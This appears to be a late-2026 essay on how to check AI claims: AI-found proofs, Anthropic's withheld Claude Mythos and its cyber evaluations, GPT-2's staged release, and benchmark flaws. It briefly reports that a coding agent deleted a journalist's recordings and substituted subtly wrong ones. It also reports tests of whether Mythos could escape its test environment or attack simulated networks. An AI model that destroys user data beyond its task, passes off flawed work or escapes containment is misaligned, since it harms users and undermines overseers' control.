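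Bloom was surprised too. Some people had taken AI's early successes as a sign that all of Erdős's problems were trivial, so on 16 April he had published a list of ten serious ones, including this one. He had expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not within about a month.

### How OpenAI announced it

In October, an executive had posted about work he had misunderstood. In May, OpenAI published the proof together with an abridged record of the model's reasoning and the companion paper by nine outside mathematicians (OpenAI, 2026). Sellke and another OpenAI researcher had asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof beforehand, and Litt wrote that he quickly convinced himself it was correct. Bloom, who had exposed the October mistake, signed the companion paper.

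OpenAI chose these nine mathematicians, and not all of them checked the full proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI. But anyone could examine the published proof, and Sawin went through every step to get his better figure. In June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) described a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. That version had 14,831 lines and assumed only two results, both published earlier. A separate Lean version of about 33,000 lines assumed the same two.

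Victor Wang, who also contributed to the companion paper, thought the checking went smoothly because the argument was only a few pages long. People might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one.

### What people disputed in May

Several early reports recalled the October mistake. Live in the Future (2026), a small website, wrote that OpenAI had "humiliated itself" seven months before, but noted that Bloom was now endorsing the result. The day after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, called the result "Clearly impressive" and told readers to check the fine print. None of these writers disputed the proof. Outside experts had confirmed it before the public heard about it, so there was little time for doubt. But a few commentators can't represent the public, and people who distrusted OpenAI may have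 ignored the news.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, however, that Marcus considered the proof AI-assisted rather than AI-generated, and called this a hard question. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to improve the presentation. Outsiders could see only an abridged record of the model's reasoning, so they had to trust OpenAI on some of this. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, added that a single success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

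Others questioned how much the result mattered. Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem* quoted Cal Newport's remark that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects revenue from mathematics to fund data centres, but it has no bearing on the model's capability. The Mathematical Association of America pointed out that the model had used ideas mathematicians already knew, but said that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

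Gowers raised a better objection, which was that a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He had at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. Even so, he bet that AI mathematics was "not about to reach a plateau" and that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

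### Seventeen million lines

Six months later, an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed he was right. Mathematicians use the zeta function to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote that until this proof people could reasonably ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

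Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, with a short note but no readable account of the argument. That day EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) warned that no independent mathematician had publicly verified it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) put the news at the end of a list of its old headlines about the problem, including a 2008 one about mathematicians rebuking a claimed proof. Both responses were reasonable, because the history of wrong claims to have proved the hypothesis gave even people who trusted AI companies grounds for doubt.

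Andrew Sutherland of MIT was already testing the files. The times below come from Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), EconoTimes, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 November, 16:43 | Sutherland finishes compiling all 175,187 parts of the proof without errors |
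| 17:18 | EconoTimes reports that there is no independent public verification |
| About 18:17 | Lean's own checking program has accepted every part |
| 19:05 | Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepts the whole proof |
| 21:19 | Con-leche, another independent checker, accepts it and confirms that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis |
| 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof |

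Public doubt among experts therefore lasted less than a day. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same result as Sutherland, so his use of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, did not weaken the verification. The communities also could not have adjusted their standards to suit Alpöge. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) explains that they applied four tests the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, and that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib.

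Alpöge had also falsely claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, which he gave as his reason for not releasing one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he admitted three days after the release that this number was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. By then Marcus had repeated the larger number in his newsletter. The admission did not undermine the theorem, because nobody had needed to trust Alpöge to accept it.

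### How much OpenAI's reputation mattered

OpenAI's unit distance proof is a better test than Anthropic's Riemann proof of whether a damaged reputation delays acceptance, because OpenAI had made the October mistake. Anthropic's proof still met more open doubt on the first day, because outsiders had checked OpenAI's before the announcement and could check Anthropic's only afterwards. If a company's record decided how quickly mathematicians accepted its proofs, OpenAI's should have met more resistance.

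The comparison is imperfect. The Riemann hypothesis was far more famous and had a long history of false proofs. Barreto, Price and DeepMind had shown by May that AI could solve some Erdős problems, which made OpenAI's claim more plausible than it would have been in October. OpenAI had also changed its behaviour. If Weil had announced the unit distance result in another post without attaching a proof, people might well have waited much longer to believe it.

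Some of OpenAI's First Proof attempts remained under review because specialists still had to read them. Since the same company made all the attempts, this suggests that acceptance depends more on how long the checking takes than on who made the claim. Bloom describes a worse case, in which people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked. He says no human will ever read them. If some of those proofs are correct, mathematicians may never find out, even though most of the people posting them have no reputation to lose.

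A famous company can also get its work checked more easily. OpenAI could ask leading mathematicians to look at its proof, and Bloom helped despite the company's embarrassment in October. Price had to rely on Barreto to find experts willing to check his results.

### Who deserves the credit

Complaints about who deserved credit for ideas, which no proof-checking program can settle, outlasted the doubts about correctness. Weil had in effect credited GPT-5 with other people's solutions. In May, Wood complained that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related work. She wrote that a human author who left this work out might never have seen it, but that the model was in some sense familiar with all of it.

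The dispute became much more serious on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model had proved that a smooth flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem and about his dealings with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) said the dispute raised the question of whether researchers could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

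The next day Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the result an incredible accomplishment, although its author was still trying to understand what had happened between the researchers and OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that, with the Lean version, nobody had to take the company's word for the mathematics. But it treated OpenAI's decision not to claim the million-dollar prize as a reason for doubt, arguing that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim it.

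The model had probably drawn on papers by the mathematicians Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. In the May companion paper, Wang asked whether they had expected an AI to turn their work into headline results that might be worth a lot of money. He also wondered whether all mathematicians who make their papers freely available want AI to use them.

### Those who were not persuaded

After the Riemann proof was certified, most critics began to question its value. Landymore called it basically incomprehensible and reported that many mathematicians doubted the usefulness of proofs they could not understand. This complaint is reasonable, because mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. A shorter proof may be possible, since Alpöge himself wrote that he bet most of this one was unnecessary.

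Lean checks the finished proof, not how Alpöge and Claude produced it, so it can't show how much credit Alpöge deserves. Marcus considered Alpöge's guidance essential, but Alpöge himself gave Claude most of the credit.

A few people kept denying that the proof was correct. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a woman who called herself a physics graduate student and said on the day of the release that she had found a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November, two days after the certification, she wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Four accounts that shared one of her posts had about 870,000 followers in total, though some people may be counted more than once. Singal writes that Marcus also helped spread her claims, although Marcus's newsletter had called the result amazing.

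According to Singal, she appealed to people already convinced that AI companies constantly exaggerate and that the industry will soon collapse. This is the closest thing to a cry-wolf effect in the reception of these proofs. But Singal, who says he has little sympathy for such sceptics, did not investigate why they distrust the companies. The sceptics may be reacting to missed promises, or they may dislike the industry for other reasons.

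Con-leche can check the whole proof in under four minutes, but it needs a powerful computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Few of the people who saw the student's posts could have run it or interpreted the result, so the rest still had to decide whom to believe.

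## Warnings the public could not check, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Anyone with a powerful enough computer could test the Riemann proof, but when a company withholds a model because of what it can do, outsiders can't test whether the company is right. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos in 2026. Many critics used the first case to argue against the second.

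### What OpenAI held back in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples of the model's fluent writing, but the company withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released only a version about 8 per cent of the size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse.

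OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although critics often recall OpenAI describing the model that way. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water and that, even on familiar topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable. Press accounts tended to omit these caveats. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a model so good at generating fake news that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

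Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported the next day that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to generate media hype.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the samples. Readers gave the medium version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the next one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the smaller second gain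 as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

By then, withholding GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had rebuilt the model, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop anyone from copying the model.

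OpenAI was probably too cautious about GPT-2, but it was more accurate about later models. It expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more coherently. Gary Marcus, who has mocked the 2019 announcement, now lists mass disinformation among the harms ChatGPT has been implicated in (Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*).

### What Anthropic announced in 2026

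On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from the company's previous best model. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

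Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on Mythos, includes several limits that the most alarmed commentators left out. Outside testers found that Mythos could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial network, or find any new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment. Anthropic also admitted that some of its own staff had overestimated the model in the first weeks of use, claiming that it had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up each claim, it found that either the contribution was real but smaller than claimed, or the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

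But the section on computer security compares Mythos only with other Anthropic models, and it gives no total for the vulnerabilities found, which Anthropic's launch posts had put in the thousands. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on security specialist Davi Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, notes that the word "thousands" appears once in 244 pages, in a passage about something else.

The columnist Thomas Friedman told New York Times readers that if a tool like Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack any major infrastructure. Banks and regulators also took the risks seriously, even if GPT-2 had been a false alarm. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that German banks consulted the authorities about the risks and that the Bank of England said AI risk testing had intensified.

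### "They said this about GPT-2"

Two months later Anthropic released successor models. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus summed up the company's method as "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had signed the GPT-2 announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos news.

According to Scientific American, no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since GPT-2, and Anthropic had released many models in the meantime. A developer's warning would be no evidence either way if the developer called every new model dangerous, but the record does not really show such a habit.

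Even people who ignored Anthropic had good reason to expect a model like Mythos. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, they would grow almost sixfold in a year.

Marcus's complaint about the June release is weaker than it sounds. In April, Anthropic had said it would use what it learned from Mythos to prepare future models for general release, and that it planned to block dangerous uses in those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, appeared on 9 June. Releasing a model with new safeguards after two months doesn't show that the model was harmless without them. But the release does mean that the restriction cost Anthropic less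 in lost sales than an indefinite ban would have, which makes the restriction weaker evidence of sincerity than it first seemed.

### Missing error rates and comparisons

Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools or said how often it reported flaws that did not exist. She said that by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, the company kept experts from checking its claims while improving its image as a careful developer.

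The error rate matters because somebody has to check each report. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports and each takes an engineer two hours to check. If 900 are correct, the engineers spend about 2.2 hours for every real flaw. If 50 are correct, they spend 40 hours, and the model may not be worth using. A company could publish the same impressive examples in either case. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, called what Anthropic had published "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating 89 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show how much of everything the model had flagged was a false alarm.

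Others thought they could already tell that Mythos was nothing special. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus argued that the Firefox test was run with an important protection switched off, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport added that the ability was not new. Anthropic's previous model had found more than 500 serious flaws, and Mythos had raised the score on one well-known security benchmark only from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent, which he called "solid incremental progress". But the same scores mean that failures fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent.

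Both men relied on an experiment by the security company Aisle, in which small, cheap models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A reader of Newport's blog noticed that Newport had counted this experiment twice, once as the work of the security expert Stanislav Fort, who ran it with Aisle, and once through the head of another company who had quoted it. The reader also pointed out that Aisle had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had started from whole programs. Khlaaf's objection applies here too, because Aisle's result means little without a false-alarm rate. A model that flagged all code as faulty would also catch every one of Anthropic's examples.

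Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them. In this case, independent verification came soon.

### What the outside testers found

AISI had early access to Mythos and published its results the same month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

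Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

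In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In about a month, Mythos had overcome one of the limits that sceptics had relied on.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Mythos with other companies' models, a comparison Anthropic had left out. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos or used benchmarks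 on which both scored near the maximum.

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spent on running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's practical advantages were more likely to be fewer false alarms overall and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

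### Who should have made the announcement

Some people who believed the danger was real still criticized how Anthropic announced it. They argued that a company that stands to gain from seeming powerful is an unreliable source on the power of its own product, especially when it announces the danger with a polished website. Anthropic could have quietly arranged access for its partners and let AISI publish the results, as AISI does for other models.

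Their opponents replied that a secret shared with dozens of organisations would probably have leaked, and people would then have accused Anthropic of staging the leak. They also thought the announcement was meant mainly for governments and security staff, who needed to act before the whole public was convinced. In most industries, people want a company to report a possible safety problem before it has conclusive proof.

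Having AISI go first would have helped with only part of the claim. AISI had tested how well Mythos attacked simulated networks, but it had not checked the thousands of flaws that Anthropic reported in real software. Nobody could publish the details of those flaws without helping attackers. Anthropic could still have published AISI's results beside its own and included rival models in its comparisons without revealing any flaws.

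### The count by December

Anthropic later published much of what Khlaaf and Schneier had asked for. By 2 November, its dashboard of flaws in open-source software showed 37,966 possible vulnerabilities found by Mythos and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those reviewed. According to Ottenheimer, an earlier update listed 23,019 findings. People had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 per cent of those checked to be real.

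That is a low rate of false alarms, but the firms, which Anthropic engaged, had reviewed only about a sixth of the findings. Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate may be higher among the rest. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and some that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic itself calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure.

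By that measure the programme has achieved much less. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12 per cent. Anthropic notes that even a released fix may not be widely installed. But fixes take time, and the dashboard leaves out any flaws that Microsoft, Apple and other partners fixed in their own products.

The dashboard also includes a ledger of 7,349 findings, which partly solves the problem of secret evidence. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but any change to the description would produce a different hash. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, outsiders can therefore confirm that it had written the description by the time it posted the hash, though the hash can't show that the flaw is real.

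By December both Anthropic and its critics had been right about some of what they said in April.

| Claim, April 2026 | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is a leap in exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Right; AISI and Epoch AI both found a large advance |
| Mythos is a leap in finding flaws | Anthropic | Unproven, because spending rose at the same time |
| Mythos is only an incremental advance | Marcus, Newport | Wrong about exploiting flaws, possibly right about finding them |
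| Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate | Khlaaf, Schneier | Right at the time; the later figure favoured Anthropic |
| Anthropic gave no comparison with existing tools | Khlaaf | Right at the time; outsiders have since filled part of the gap |
| The consequences "could be severe" | Anthropic | Untestable, because "could" can't be proved wrong |
| Wide access would let any criminal hack major infrastructure | Friedman | Not tested, because Anthropic restricted the April model |

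The lack of a catastrophe doesn't settle the dispute between Anthropic and its critics, since it could mean either that the restriction and the early repairs worked or that there was never much danger. Programmers who spent years correcting dates in old software before 2000 had the same problem, because their success made the warnings look foolish. A better test would be whether attackers used many of the flaws in the ledger before anyone fixed them.

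### Matt Shumer's essay

In February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement, Matt Shumer published an essay warning that AI was about to upend ordinary people's work. It soon had nearly 50 million views on X. Many readers remembered that in 2024 his model Reflection 70B had failed to reproduce the scores he reported. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and brought up Reflection 70B, but he also raised technical objections.

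Shumer's record was a good reason to doubt any claim that depended on his word, such as his statement that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. It mattered much less for judging what the latest programming tools could do, because anyone could pay for the same tools and try them.

| What Shumer wrote | Kind of claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI no longer needs him for technical work | Personal testimony | Outsiders can't check it |
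| AI can build a whole app from a short description | Checkable in February | Right, though it did not always succeed |
| The result is usually perfect | Checkable in February | Overstated; other users reported serious mistakes |
| AI is completing longer and longer tasks in METR's tests | Checkable in February | Right, but he left out that the measure requires only 50 per cent success |
| People should assume their jobs will soon disappear | Prediction | Not borne out after ten months; "soon" sets no deadline |

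Marcus conceded that something had changed. A skilled programmer he knew told him that one could now describe a program, leave the AI to write it and sometimes get the right answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper also found Anthropic's coding agent sometimes perfect, but it once deleted the recordings of English sounds she had obtained for an app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones of its own. Shumer was therefore roughly right about ability but wrong about reliability. METR's measure has since risen to about a working week, so he was also right about the direction of progress.

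Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI was completing complex work at record speed, which Marcus disputed. But they thought it irresponsible to compare the moment to the start of the COVID pandemic and tell people that their jobs and savings were at risk. They favour laws that limit restrictions on AI, and worried that frightened legislators would pass laws restricting it instead. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare people. The comparison was wrong if it meant that life would change as quickly as it did in early 2020, and nobody could score it as a forecast if it meant only that most people were paying too little attention.

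### Whether a warning can be an overpromise

Few of the best-known warnings about AI predicted that a particular system would end the world. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast a miss before 2043. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. That charge is fair only if the advocates predicted that those particular systems would.

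Many supposed false alarms were proposals for regulation. Someone who wants controls on models above a certain size may think a disaster unlikely but too serious to risk, just as a government can set a speed limit without predicting that every faster driver will crash. Some advocates set their limits badly, though. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, which Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already exceeded. When such models turn out to be harmless, people reasonably trust the group's next proposal less, even though the group had made no prediction.

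A safety warning can still be an overpromise, just as a booster's claim can. Anthropic's claim that Mythos could exploit flaws far better than earlier models would have been an overpromise if AISI's and Epoch's results had contradicted it. Like Sam Altman's "may", the statement that the consequences "could be severe" can't be proved wrong, so it should earn little credit. An advocate who expects dangerous AI within ten years should say so, and accept being accused of crying wolf if it hasn't appeared by then.

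In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei denied in August 2026 that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason for the public's negative view of AI. He blamed decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and said that most people now see promises that AI will cure cancer as deceptive. Amodei has issued many such warnings himself, so he has an interest in this explanation. AI scientists' low ratings for unintended consequences in the Annenberg surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that people have stopped believing the warnings.

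## How to tell a verified gain from a promotional claim

Few people could test Claude Mythos in April 2026, but anyone could read how AISI had tested it and what AISI had been unable to show. A reader without access to a model can still ask how good the evidence is, both for a company's announcement and for a critic's forecast.

### Six steps

Taking the steps in this order saves effort because nobody can check a claim before knowing exactly what it is, and a good outside check often resolves the later questions too.

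| Step | Overpromise it catches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the exact claim | Words that suggest more than happened | Kevin Weil's "found solutions", when GPT-5 had located published ones |
| 2. Find out who checked it | Results that depend on the claimant's word | Matt Shumer's scores for Reflection 70B |
| 3. Ask if the testers fixed the test beforehand and kept it out of the training data | Scores that reflect preparation or memory | The 1954 translation demonstration, on sentences the linguists had prepared |
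| 4. Count the attempts and the human help | A lucky or assisted success that looks normal | Tesla's remotely operated robots |
| 5. Find the comparison and the cost | An advance over rivals that took an easier or cheaper test | Gemini Ultra's record MMLU score, from a more generous test method than the one behind GPT-4's score |
| 6. Ask what would show it false | Claims that no result could contradict | Any statement that AI "could" transform work |

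A useful first step is to rewrite the claim with a task, a number and a date. If the announcement doesn't give enough information to do this, the claim is too vague to check. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers who talk to journalists to explain what a word such as "reason" means in context and to describe the benchmark behind a claim.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced a programming benchmark with an 81 per cent lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that the test accepts) than a rival called SWE-bench Pro. Later, they use the same 81 per cent for all grading errors, compared with "other leading benchmarks". These are different claims, so a reader would have to ask which one the figure refers to before checking it.

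### Why an outside check can replace a good reputation

In the earlier model of announcements, a company had a 0.3 chance of making a real gain in any quarter. Suppose that outside testers pass 95 per cent of real gains and 2 per cent of false ones. The chance that a gain is real if it passes is

(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.95.

This calculation does not use the company's record. A listener who also takes the announcement into account should start from a belief that depends on the record, but after the check, the record makes little difference to what the listener should believe.

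| Record of the company | Belief after the announcement | Belief if the gain passes the check | Belief if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| One false claim | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Listener is certain it is promotional | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

Before the check, a bad record costs the company up to 22 points of belief. After a pass, it costs about two.

The most important number here is the 2 per cent of false gains that the testers pass. If the company supplies the data or chooses the test, that share might rise to 20 per cent, and a pass would raise belief from 0.3 to only 0.67. A company could also commission five separate checks in private and publish one that it passed. A false gain would then have a 10 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the published pass should raise belief to about 0.82. A company's reputation matters again in these cases, because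 a dishonest company is more likely to interfere with the check or hide the failures.

### Five ways of checking

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A proof is valid | It can't show that the theorem is new or that AI did the work |
| Hidden benchmark | A model can answer questions it has not seen | Questions leak, graders make mistakes, and outsiders can't inspect the test |
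| Outside evaluator with early access | An unreleased model has a certain ability | Time is short, and the company may withhold evidence |
| Randomised trial | AI helps people do a task faster or better | It is slow, and people may refuse to work without AI |
| Deployment count | People use the product | Use can grow without better results, and human help may be out of sight |

Deployment counts are the strongest evidence when a regulator collects them, as California does for Waymo's rides, but they are weaker evidence for office work. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude Code wrote about 4 per cent of the changes programmers saved on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The estimate shows that many people were using Claude Code, but AI can add lines and changes to a program without making the program do more.

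### A programming test that wore out

Flaws in a benchmark can make AI progress look stalled. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers reviewed each problem. By February 2026 progress seemed to be slowing, since the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

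*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected correct repairs that used another name. A model that solved every problem except the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent, so scores near 81 per cent had little room left to rise.

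Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. The projects are public, and companies train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a problem's identifier, the model reproduced the problem's description and the human-written fix. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain, so the scores couldn't show whether progress in AI programming had slowed. OpenAI's admission is more believable because it also casts doubt on the scores of OpenAI's own models.

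Scores also depend on how the test is set up. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix.

Cognition, the maker of Devin, designed FrontierCode to avoid some of these problems. It keeps the tasks private, and the people who maintain each project wrote the grading criteria. The criteria are based on whether the maintainers would accept the model's code into the project, which is a higher standard than whether it works. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new function. It did so for the first line of a long warning but printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, but the code failed the grading because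 a later change to the function could split the message.

Cognition released a harder version in October, with tasks that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. These are some of the scores in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
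| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 |

Plotting both versions on one chart would make AI appear to get much worse, although the models are the same. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Because the tasks are private, outsiders have to trust Cognition that they are fair, and Cognition has its own interests because it sells Devin and trains programming models. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, also appears in a customer story by Anthropic, whose model leads the ranking. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Claude Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. But SWE-2, which appears to be Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth in the new version of the benchmark, and a company rigging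 the test would be very unlikely to choose that result. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info", which seems fair.

### Right once or right every time

A model that answers 97 per cent of questions correctly will still fail about half the time on a chain of twenty steps, if its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting four answers in a row right is 89 per cent (0.97⁴), and for twenty it is 54 per cent.

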